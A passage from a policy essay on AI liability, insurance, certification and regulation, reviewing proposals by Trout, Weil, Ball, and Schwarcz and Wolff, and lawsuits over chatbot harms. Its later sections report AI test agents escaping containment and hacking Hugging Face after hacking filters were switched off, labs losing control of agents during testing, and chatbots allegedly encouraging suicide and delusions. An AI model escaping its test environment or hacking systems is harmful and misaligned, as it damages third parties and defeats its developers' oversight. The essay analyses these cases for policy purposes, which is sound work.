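Cars provide more evidence, but it is mixed. Insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, nearly a decade before federal action. The institute developed crash ratings and lobbied the government to require airbags in new cars. Trout and colleagues write that this contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. It may well have, but the institute can't have contributed to any of the fall before 1959, and since then roads, medicine and traffic laws have changed as well as cars.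 Insurers' lobbying for compulsory airbags was useful, but it is not a substitute for regulation.

Two studies that Trout cites look at car insurance more directly. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied traffic deaths and found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers bought insurance. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer when monitored. That is impressive evidence for monitoring, but the study compares insured drivers with more and less supervision, so it doesn't show that they drove more safely than they would have without insurance.

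Workers' compensation is the closest of the four cases to what Trout wants for AI. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault. Trout writes that insurers then employed inspectors and safety engineers, and that better technology and safety practices halved injury rates between 1926 and 1945.

Little of that fall can be credited to insurers with any confidence. New machinery could have reduced injuries without them, and the period includes the Great Depression and the Second World War, which greatly changed who was working and how hard. The new liability is an even bigger problem, because it gave employers a reason to prevent injuries whether or not they bought insurance. By Trout's definition, insurers deserve credit only for the improvement beyond what liability alone would have produced. Measuring that would require comparing insured employers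 with similar employers who faced the same liability but paid the claims themselves, and Trout offers no such comparison. The case is better evidence for strict liability and insurance together than for insurance by itself.

### Why insurers need liability

A liability insurer cares about harm only if it might have to pay for it. Suppose the invented company's victims win damages in only one accident out of five. The insurer then expects to pay $2 million a year without the precaution and $1 million with it. It can't cut the premium by more than $1 million, so the company won't spend $2 million on the precaution. Victims would have to win at least 40% of the time for the discount to cover the cost. If they never won, the insurer would expect to pay nothing, and neither it nor the company would have a financial reason to prevent accidents, even if the law forced the company to buy a policy.

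*Outsourcing Regulation* also allows for an arrangement in which the law imposes no liability and the people at risk buy their own insurance. This can work for a house, because the insurer can ask its own customer to replace the wiring. It is much less promising for AI, because a victim's health insurer has no contract with the developer and can't make it test a model more carefully.

An insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, an insurer has a reason to bring careless developers up to the accepted standard of care but little reason to push anyone beyond it. Trout points out that an insurer with a monopoly might prefer the standard to stay low, because new research could reveal better precautions that courts might then expect all of its customers to take. This complicates his plan, which calls for a single insurer so that it can keep the benefits of the research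 it funds. He therefore proposes making developers strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, a position close to Weil's.

### When insurers fail

Trout expects insurers to fail as regulators in many situations. The worst is when defeating lawsuits costs less than preventing injuries, which he accepts has happened in cyber insurance. Insurers also struggle when injuries take decades to appear. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued too late for higher premiums to change how anyone had treated them. Crime is difficult because criminals adapt, and a policy that covers ransoms may make its owner a more attractive target. If technology changes quickly, an insurer may not know which precautions will still be useful next year.

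Small policies are another weak point. Insurers often enter a new market by selling limited cover and adjusting their prices as claims come in. They might learn about minor AI accidents this way, but waiting for a series of catastrophes to learn how to price them would be unacceptable. Trout argues that insurers would study these risks in advance only if they had a great deal of money at stake. No insurer could cover human extinction, but he hopes that preventing smaller disasters would also make extinction less likely. Weil's proposal for punitive damages relies on a similar assumption.

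Research on pollution insurance, which he cites, gives some support to his emphasis on large risks. Insurance seems to have reduced rare, serious accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it had little benefit for frequent, minor pollution or made it worse. He relies mostly on economic theory, though, and admits that few studies of policyholders are strong enough to show whether insurance greatly reduces losses.

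Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) set out the general case against this view in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. They accept that insurers try to control moral hazard, but think it misleading to expect insurance to replace safety regulation or add much to it. Their argument about competition applies directly to the research that Trout wants insurers to fund. Suppose an insurer charges a company $10 million a year and spends $8 million helping it adopt a safer practice, which cuts expected claims to $5 million. The insurer saves $5 million in the first year. At renewal, a rival that spent nothing can offer the company a premium of little more than $5 million. The first insurer has to match it or lose the customer, so it never recovers most of the other $3 million, even though the practice reduces claims by enough to cover its cost in under two years.

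A monopoly would avoid this problem. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance that found monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses. But most insurers have competitors, and when competition is fierce, they may also charge too little and ask too few questions for fear of losing business.

Abraham and Schwarcz also object to counting deductibles among the ways insurers make people careful. A company that pays the first $40 million of every loss is careful about that $40 million because that part is uninsured. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a surprisingly large effect on behavior. That may be true, but it is a reason to buy less insurance, and it doesn't show that insuring the rest of the loss makes anyone safer.

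The two sides partly agree. Trout says Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses, and he doesn't expect the ordinary insurance market to make frontier AI much safer. He thinks the government would have to encourage developers to form a specialized mutual insurer, or force insurers to create a joint company to cover the developers.

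## The case for relying on regulation or certification instead

Trout's plan needs a lot of government help. A government willing to provide it could instead write safety rules itself, or license private experts to write them. Several critics of liability prefer one of these approaches, although they disagree about how much room to leave for lawsuits.

### What cyber insurance suggests about AI

Daniel Schwarcz, who co-wrote *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School, expect liability to do little for AI safety. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, base this on what cyber insurers have done since California passed the first American data breach notification law in 2002. They set out the steps more fully a month later in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and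 Insurance* (2025):

1. Companies that face new liability will buy insurance against it, so insurers will help decide which safeguards AI companies adopt.
2. Insurers will lack data. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI.
3. Insurers will struggle to tell safe companies from dangerous ones. Few employ people who could audit an advanced model, and brokers and customers will press them to keep their checks light.
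4. Insurers will not know which safeguards to require, since experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as testing and transparency.
5. A fault in one widely used model could hit many policyholders at once, so insurers will limit or exclude the largest losses.

If all this is right, insurers will base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spends money on safety will save its insurer money without getting a lower premium. This is the flat-premium row of the earlier table, in which the company skips the precaution. Insurers would still want to reduce claims, but Schwarcz and Wolff expect them to do it by hiring lawyers or requiring symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

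Schwarcz and Wolff concede that AI differs from cyber risk in ways that might help insurers. Nearly all cyber incidents are deliberate, and attackers change their methods when companies improve their defenses. AI systems also cause harm by accident, and because accidents don't adapt to defenses, past losses should in theory be a better guide to future ones. They accept that insurers may learn to predict self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide, and that a few insurers have for years sold guarantees of a particular AI system's performance. But they think most AI is changing too fast for the same methods to work.

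Insurers could also find AI harder to cover than cyber risk. Companies now buy most of their cyber cover in standalone policies, while AI losses may fall under general liability, cyber or professional liability policies. Each group of underwriters may therefore see too few AI losses to become expert in them.

The prediction that insurers will avoid catastrophes is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because insurance weakens liability only for the losses it covers. Suppose the invented company can buy cover for just the first $50 million of a $100 million loss, at a price that doesn't depend on its precautions. If it has $50 million of its own to lose, the $2 million precaution saves it $2.5 million a year and is worth taking. Schwarcz and Wolff suggest that companies may ignore the largest risks when they can't buy large policies. Some may, but they would be misjudging their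 own risks, and Trout thinks insurers could help correct that.

Trout, replying to their article, argues that even crude premiums do some good. A premium based on size and industry ignores how careful a company is, but it still rises as the company does more. The invented company would earn $4 million a year from a second operation. If its insurer charged a flat $10 million for each operation, the company wouldn't open the second one, which is the right decision for society.

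Basing premiums on a developer's activity works only if the insurer measures the right activity. A frontier developer earns revenue by selling access to its models, but some of the danger comes from training and testing them. If premiums were based on revenue, a developer that tested a much more dangerous model without selling it would pay no more.

### Would regulators know any better?

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require AI companies to report harms and to carry out audits and tests, without waiting for insurers to work out what is safe. They see cybersecurity as a warning. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the cyber insurance market, because officials hoped insurers would spread good security practices. The federal government did not enact a broad reporting law for attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff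 think everyone, including insurers, would have learned much more about which defenses work if reporting had been required earlier.

They praise California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, but caps fines at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A fine of at most a thousandth of the damage is a weak deterrent, so the law will have to work mainly by making companies disclose information.

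Weil gives supporters of regulation the same reply he gave about juries, that agencies also have to estimate the risk, and have to do it sooner. Some safety rules are clearly worth their cost, but Weil thinks developers would probably follow those anyway if they expected to pay for the harm they cause. When a rule's value is less clear, an agency would have to estimate how dangerous the models are, what the rule would cost and how much it would help. He expects even a capable agency to make some rules too strict and others too lax. He also doubts that any rules short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain capability could ensure that advanced AI is safe.

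Trout gives an example in which insurers estimated a risk better than the government did. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report expected one for every 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, that would mean an incident every four years rather than every 200. Trout says the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. This is an impressive result, but it is a single example, and reactor designs changed more slowly than frontier AI models, which change every few months.

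The shared lack of knowledge is a good objection to detailed technical rules but a weaker one to compulsory reporting. An agency can require a company to report an accident without knowing how to prevent the next one. It can also demand records that an insurer might not request for fear of losing the company as a customer. Those powers would help with missing data and superficial checks. They wouldn't show which safeguards work, and Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators would also struggle to determine this. Audits are harder to get right than reporting because somebody has to decide what a developer must do to pass.

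Trout also supports California's transparency law, because insurers need the information as much as regulators do. The two sides therefore disagree less about reporting than about who should use that information to demand safer behavior.

### Lawsuits as a stopgap

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) also prefer regulation. But they doubt that the United States will adopt adequate rules soon, and think tort law can help fill the gap because victims can already sue under it. In one of their examples, researchers at an AI company ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company might have to pay damages for careless containment even if no regulator had written rules for AI.

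They would keep lawsuits even after good regulation was in place. A company may find it easier to influence one agency than courts in fifty states, and a court can judge a new kind of accident on its facts while an agency is still updating its rules.

Lawsuits can also encourage companies to obey regulations. Suppose a regulator requires the invented company to take its $2 million precaution, but has a 10% chance each year of catching a violation, and the fine is $5 million. The expected fine is $500,000 a year, so the company would save money by breaking the rule. But courts treat breaking a safety rule as powerful evidence of negligence. If the company expected to lose every lawsuit, it would face another $10 million a year in expected damages, and obeying the rule would be much cheaper. The company could still lose in court if it obeyed, because judges normally treat a regulator's requirements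 as a minimum.

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that lawsuits can't replace regulation. A case may take years, and most cases end in a settlement that sets no precedent. Some harms, such as election interference, don't fit the kinds of injury that tort law covers. Like Trout, they also worry about overconfident developers. A regulation would bind those developers whatever they believed about their models.

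Weil would reverse the priorities, with liability as the main policy and regulation filling the gaps. He agrees that courts may move too slowly, which is another reason he wants legislatures to set the liability rules before any accident happens. For overconfident developers, he would rely on compulsory insurance. A developer could release a dangerous model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to provide enough money to pay claims.

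Weil acknowledges that this is partly regulation. It would work much like a licensing system, except that insurers and investors would decide who could release a model. The plan therefore depends on insurers being able to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that they can. An insurer that couldn't do this might charge every developer the same high price. That would slow them all down, but it wouldn't give any of them a reason to be safer than its competitors.

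Weil doesn't expect liability to solve every problem. A company may be unable to stop a foreign government's hackers from stealing its model, however much it would have to pay if they succeeded. He thinks preventing such thefts may require some direct regulation and government help with security. American courts may also be unable to reach developers in other countries.

In 2026, Ramakrishnan criticized tort law more sharply, calling it "actively perverse" in certain respects because the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from looking for dangers. The 2024 article had suggested some remedies, such as a law that would require developers to investigate and document risks and let them use that work as evidence of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan now says frontier AI urgently needs government bodies, or credibly neutral outside experts, with the power to investigate developers and reduce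 the risks.

### Legal protection in exchange for certification

Dean Ball would also rely on outside experts, but he would make certification voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes rewarding certified developers by protecting them from lawsuits over what other people do with their models. He was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned the idea into model legislation.

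Ball accepts that a developer should usually pay for harm it causes directly. If an OpenAI model escaped during testing and began defrauding people, he thinks the company could and probably should be liable. He objects to making developers pay when customers misuse their products. Victims of a phone scam can't sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a criminal uses its electricity.

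He thinks AI is becoming a similar foundation for the rest of the economy. Courts generally hold companies responsible only for foreseeable harm, but intelligence is involved in everything people do, so almost any misuse of a general-purpose model might count as foreseeable. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. If a business harmed someone with Manus, a Chinese start-up's agent that used models from Anthropic and Alibaba, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if it was barely at fault.

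The comparison with older technologies is useful but incomplete, because an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can monitor how customers use it, while a phone company can't make its telephones refuse to help with fraud. Ball himself lists both safeguards among the jobs that only the developer can take primary responsibility for. He also notes that many of the older industries are heavily regulated, and he wants something to replace lawsuits.

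He doesn't want that to be a central government agency. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens could lobby it to make AI less useful. Governments also tend to adopt new technology slowly, and Congress might not provide enough money. Ball says the Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, lacks the funding to properly enforce export controls on AI chips, although the controls have had support from both parties.

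Under one proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies or stay out of the system. Each body would audit its participating developers once a year and could withdraw their certificates. While certified, a developer couldn't be sued in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

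OpenAI would still be liable for the July break-in under this plan, because no customer was using its agents. But in Weil's example, somebody gets around a model's safeguards to run an internet scam, and there certification would probably protect the developer even if it had been somewhat careless. The victims would have to pursue the scammer, who might be impossible to find. Ball notes that the federal vaccine injury program delivers an estimated 85% of its money to victims, a much larger share than lawsuits do, but his outline includes no similar fund for victims of AI misuse.

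The protection would also weaken a developer's reasons to improve. Suppose the $1 million monitoring technique from the earlier example would reduce misuse by customers, but certification doesn't require it. Under negligence, a developer that skipped it would risk a court someday calling it a reasonable precaution, especially after competitors had adopted it. A certified developer could ignore the technique until the standards changed. This is why van der Merwe and colleagues warn that conditional protection could freeze safety practices at an early stage.

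Ball hopes competition among the private bodies will keep their standards current. In an earlier essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he considered a looser arrangement that would let a company reject the industry's best practices, try something it thought was better and rely on its liability insurance if it was wrong. Developers would have the same choice under his later plan, because certification is voluntary. Ball also suggests weaker protection that would stop at some level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Another option is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

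### Who chooses the certifier?

If developers can choose among private certifying bodies, they may choose the most lenient. Ball proposes to discourage this by putting all of a negligent body's clients at risk. If a body negligently certified a developer whose model then caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the body's license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection.

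The threat of closure would have to be fairly strong. A developer might save $3 million a year by using a lenient certifier, but lose protection worth $10 million if the government closed that certifier. It would switch to a stricter one only if it thought the yearly chance of closure was above 30%. The commission might also hesitate to punish several careful companies for one company's accident, particularly if the careful companies made up most of the industry.

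In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil, now at the University of Houston, argues that competition would lead certifiers to lower their standards. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers shopped around for favorable ratings of their own securities. He also argues that to catch lenient certifiers, a government would need the technical expertise and independence it supposedly lacks. If it had them, there would be much less reason to use private certifiers.

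He may exaggerate how much expertise the government would need. Even officials who can't judge an AI model can check whether a certifier has lied about its methods or hidden a conflict of interest. But those checks wouldn't catch an honest certifier whose standards were too easy to meet.

Supporters of certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories. Weil thinks its history supports his plan, because it earned its reputation while it answered to the fire insurers that backed it. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and this still works fairly well because their customers don't want to buy products that might hurt them. Weil expects much less pressure from AI customers, since many of the people at risk won't be customers.

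He would therefore have insurers check the models. They could hire the same specialists a certifier would, but they would have to pay claims if those specialists were wrong. The government would set a minimum level of cover and make sure insurers could pay, without having to decide which models were safe.

Developers would choose and pay their insurers too, though. The risk of paying claims gives an insurer a much stronger reason to be careful than a certifier has, but it doesn't remove the pressure to please customers. Schwarcz and Wolff write that many cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires partly because better checks would upset their clients.

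Weil concedes that an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor when it comes to extreme catastrophes, because such events are very unlikely and the insurer couldn't pay for one. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect.

### What the new state laws provide

An earlier version of California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, was close to Ball's proposal. It would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private organization. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but Newsom signed a different version on September 9.

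The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no liability shield. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could cite an audit as evidence of care, and a victim could presumably try to use an unfavorable one against the developer.

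This is close to how courts already treat compliance with safety standards, so the law gives developers little legal reason to volunteer for an audit. They might still want one to reassure customers or insurers. The law also partly addresses the conflict of interest. Developers may pay a verifier at market rates, but payment can't depend on the result, and the agency must have procedures for suspending verifiers whose conflicts impair their independence. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own independence standards, according to CIO Dive. Neither law removes a verifier's interest in being rehired.

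Connecticut's law appears to offer developers more. According to an official summary (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organizations under a pilot program, followed by an evaluation and recommendations. Weil says certification would help companies in court without shielding them completely. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* describes a voluntary "safe harbor" under the same department, in which participation provides a legal presumption. The other side can usually rebut a presumption, so this would be closer to Ball's weaker option than to the full protection he prefers.

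The federal FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require verification of the largest developers. They would have to hire licensed organizations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Congress wouldn't need to offer legal protection to persuade developers to take part, but Weil's objection would still apply, because developers would typically choose and pay their auditors.

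## Whether lawsuits can reach AI developers

Legal protection in exchange for certification is worth something to a developer only if victims would otherwise have a decent chance of winning in court. The same is true of liability insurance.

Suppose a developer is testing how well its AI agents can hack, and one of them escapes and breaks into a company that runs online bookings for hotels. It corrupts the company's database and takes the service offline for a week. The company spends $500,000 on repairs and loses $1.5 million in fees, and the hotels lose $8 million in bookings, for a total of $10 million.

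RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, is a primer on the American rules that would apply if an AI model caused large-scale harm or if people used one to cause it. The rules vary from state to state, and judges made most of them.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, may soon give courts more guidance. It announced its project on AI liability in *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Geistfeld leads the project, and Ramakrishnan is now also one of the reporters who draft its text. The institute scheduled a meeting on a draft for June 2026. Both men have doubts about strict liability, so the project seems unlikely to recommend it for AI in general. Its recommendations won't bind any court, although judges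 often follow the institute's work.

### When an agent escapes

The bookings company would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, which should be fairly easy. American law generally requires people to take reasonable care when their own activities could injure others or damage their property, and the hacking test was the developer's own activity. Duty is harder to establish when a defendant fails to protect someone from a danger it didn't create.

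The agent can't owe anyone a duty, because it isn't a legal person. An employer is automatically responsible for an employee's negligence at work, but applying that rule to software would be new. To win, the company would probably have to identify a careless decision by the people who ran the test. A California law that Governor Newsom signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, so the law doesn't make them strictly liable.

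The July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests what evidence of carelessness might look like. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that has sued over the break-in, alleges that OpenAI switched off the filters that restrict hacking and then failed to supervise the agents carefully, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it had no warning.

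OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. That is a limited defense against a negligence claim, because courts can find that a whole industry has been slow to adopt an obvious precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owners responsible. Victims therefore have a better chance of winning negligence claims than Weil's account suggests, although juries usually take normal industry practice seriously.

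It is also hard to prove what happened inside a company that publishes little about its safety work. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs are too secretive about their tests and safeguards for anyone to verify their claims or establish liability properly. A plaintiff can demand internal records, but usually only after a judge has let the case go ahead. OpenAI published technical and independent reports about the July break-in, which give outsiders more information than usual, but the victim of another attack might never learn whose agent had carried it out.

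A careless developer is liable only if its carelessness caused the harm. If it forgot to switch on a monitoring system, but its expert shows that the system would have missed the attack anyway, it would owe nothing for forgetting. Courts also limit liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. That shouldn't be a problem here, because a developer that gives its agents hacking tasks can foresee that one of them might hack something. Bonta makes a similar point about OpenAI, which had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A victim would have more trouble if an agent with an ordinary office task did something nobody had seen before.

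The biggest obstacle for hacking victims who sue may be that their losses are often purely financial. In negligence cases, courts usually refuse to compensate such losses, meaning those that don't result from an injury or damage to the plaintiff's own property. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a gas leak had driven thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and the California Supreme Court held that local businesses couldn't recover the income they lost as a result.

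The hotels would therefore probably recover none of their $8 million. The bookings company would have a better chance of recovering its $2 million if a court treated its corrupted database as damaged property, but courts disagree about whether data counts. Even if the company recovered the full amount, the developer would pay for only 20% of the harm. In the earlier example, a $2 million precaution was worth taking only if the company expected to pay for at least 40% of the harm it caused, so a developer in the same position would skip it.

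Anti-hacking laws avoid some of this difficulty. California's computer access law lets the owner of a system recover losses such as the cost of investigating a break-in, without proof of physical damage. But it applies only to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. LASST argues that OpenAI's agents knowingly gained such access, and that employees or officers caused it with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". Treating an AI agent's knowledge as the company's would be new. Unless a court does this, the victim needs evidence of what particular people at the company knew, which is usually harder to get than evidence that they were careless.

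### When a customer is involved

Now suppose the agent never escaped, and a criminal paid to use it against the bookings company. The developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. That argument sometimes succeeds, but courts often reject it when the risk of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), for example, the court held a landlord liable to a tenant attacked in the hallway, because the landlord had let security decline despite repeated crimes in the building.

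A developer may have less warning than that landlord did, and it has to judge millions of customers it has never met. In a Canadian test of developers' liability, British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A ruling there wouldn't bind American courts. Congress could also settle the question by law, as it did in 2005 when it protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. Ball's certification plan would give AI developers similar protection, but with conditions.

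A developer's terms of use don't bind a stranger like the bookings company, but they can severely limit what a customer recovers. OpenAI's consumer terms cap its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous year, so a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Courts often won't enforce such caps against claims of fraud or gross negligence, and sellers generally can't use them to avoid paying for physical injuries caused by a defective product. After a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted Delta Air Lines in 2024, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a gross negligence claim despite the companies' contract.

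Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, stops people from suing a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It has little to do with a break-in, because the bookings company isn't complaining about anything the developer published. It could matter if a chatbot gave a criminal instructions or spread a lie about someone. But a chatbot writes its own answers, so they are hard to see as somebody else's information, except perhaps when it quotes a web page. Ball argues more broadly in his Hyperdimensional essay that no law protects software as such from liability.

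Victims would also like courts to treat AI as a product, because companies can be strictly liable for selling defective products. Courts have traditionally reserved the term for physical objects and have often treated software as a service. Even if courts did treat AI as a product, that wouldn't help the victim of an escaped test agent much, because product liability applies to things that companies sell or distribute. And in many states, a victim who alleges a defective design has to show that its risks outweighed its benefits, often by pointing to a safer alternative, which in practice is close to proving negligence.

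A victim would have to overcome all of these obstacles to win. If the victim had an 80% chance on each of five independent issues, they would win the case only 33% of the time. A developer might still pay to avoid a trial, especially if its internal records were embarrassing.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

The cases furthest along concern people who died or became seriously ill after long conversations with chatbots. These plaintiffs don't have the hotels' problem, because tort law compensates death and physical injury more readily than other harms. Causation is much harder for them to prove, since developers can point to many other possible causes of a suicide.

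Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. She allowed product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas expressed in its conversations, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. Garcia still had to prove her allegations, and the ruling doesn't bind other judges.

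Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others, on terms that weren't immediately available (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). She therefore never had to prove her claims. A settlement can deter a company as well as a verdict can, because both cost money. But it doesn't establish that chatbots are products or that this one caused the death, and other companies can't learn from a secret settlement how much to expect to pay.

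Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* describes a defense that combines several of the obstacles above. The company says that Raine misused ChatGPT and broke its terms, which forbid asking for advice about suicide. It also says that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The family's lawyer replies that Raine used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to act.

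Lawsuits over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, are more relevant to catastrophic risk. Soelberg killed Adams and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. The claim for Adams's death is on behalf of a third party, and it seeks to hold OpenAI liable for a killing that someone else committed. In April 2026, a federal judge let Soelberg's estate continue its lawsuit alongside the state-court lawsuit over Adams's death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued that the estate's lawsuit improperly duplicated the other one, so the judge didn't have to decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

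Plaintiffs are filing lawsuits against AI developers faster than courts are deciding them. In October, the nonprofit Tech Justice Law and two partner firms filed three more against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two on behalf of people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). As of November 2026, none of the ChatGPT cases appears to have reached a verdict.

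The companies have nevertheless changed their products. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in autumn 2025, about a year after Garcia sued and before it settled. This is the clearest safety change on record, because it removed the activity the families blamed instead of adding another warning. OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raine family sued. Thubron reports that OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though it relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later.

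It is hard to know how much of this was due to the threat of damages, because parents, child safety groups and legislators were pressing the companies at the same time, and California passed new chatbot laws in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports that the lawsuits had helped to attract that scrutiny. So the lawsuits may well have made chatbots safer, but partly through publicity, which would have worked even if the families were certain to lose in court.

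### False statements by AI

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, one of the summaries that appear above Google's search results. The company said the overview had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers had cancelled contracts as a result. The usual bar on claims for purely financial losses doesn't apply, because defamation law covers damage to reputation. A federal judge sent the case back to state court without deciding whether Google was liable. In lawsuits over false statements, much depends on how the court treats warnings.

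In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let part of author James Keene's lawsuit against Google proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene says that Google's AI Overviews wrongly described him as serving a life sentence for murder, and that they still contained false claims about him in late September, a year after his case reached federal court. If he is right, either the pending lawsuit wasn't enough to make Google fix the problem, or Google couldn't fix it reliably.

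ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company, partly because it had warned users about mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. In June 2026, a Munich court took nearly the opposite view of warnings, after Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the answers, but the court replied that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check them, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*. The court held that the overviews were Google's own content. Google is contesting the decision (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

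Under the Georgia approach, a developer can reduce its liability just by adding a disclaimer, whereas under the Munich approach it has to make the answers more accurate or stop giving them.

### The lawsuits over the July break-in

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff for the July break-in, but it isn't part of LASST's lawsuit. It had worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach. It said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, so any compensation might be small compared with the danger. Weil's punitive damages for near misses would cover that difference.

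LASST sued OpenAI in September under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff sue only if it has lost money or property. The group says it had to divert resources to educate regulators and the public about the break-in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", and LASST's link to the break-in is much less direct than Hugging Face's. LASST wants an injunction, and a private plaintiff can't get damages under this law.

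State attorneys general don't have to show that they lost anything. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November, also arguing that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights shared by the whole community. He wants a court order, any profits from the alleged violations, and a $2,500 penalty for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as a violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted every Californian whom the company had misled about safety, a million of them would bring the total to $5 billion. Penalties on that scale would mainly discourage misleading statements, and a developer could avoid them by promising less.

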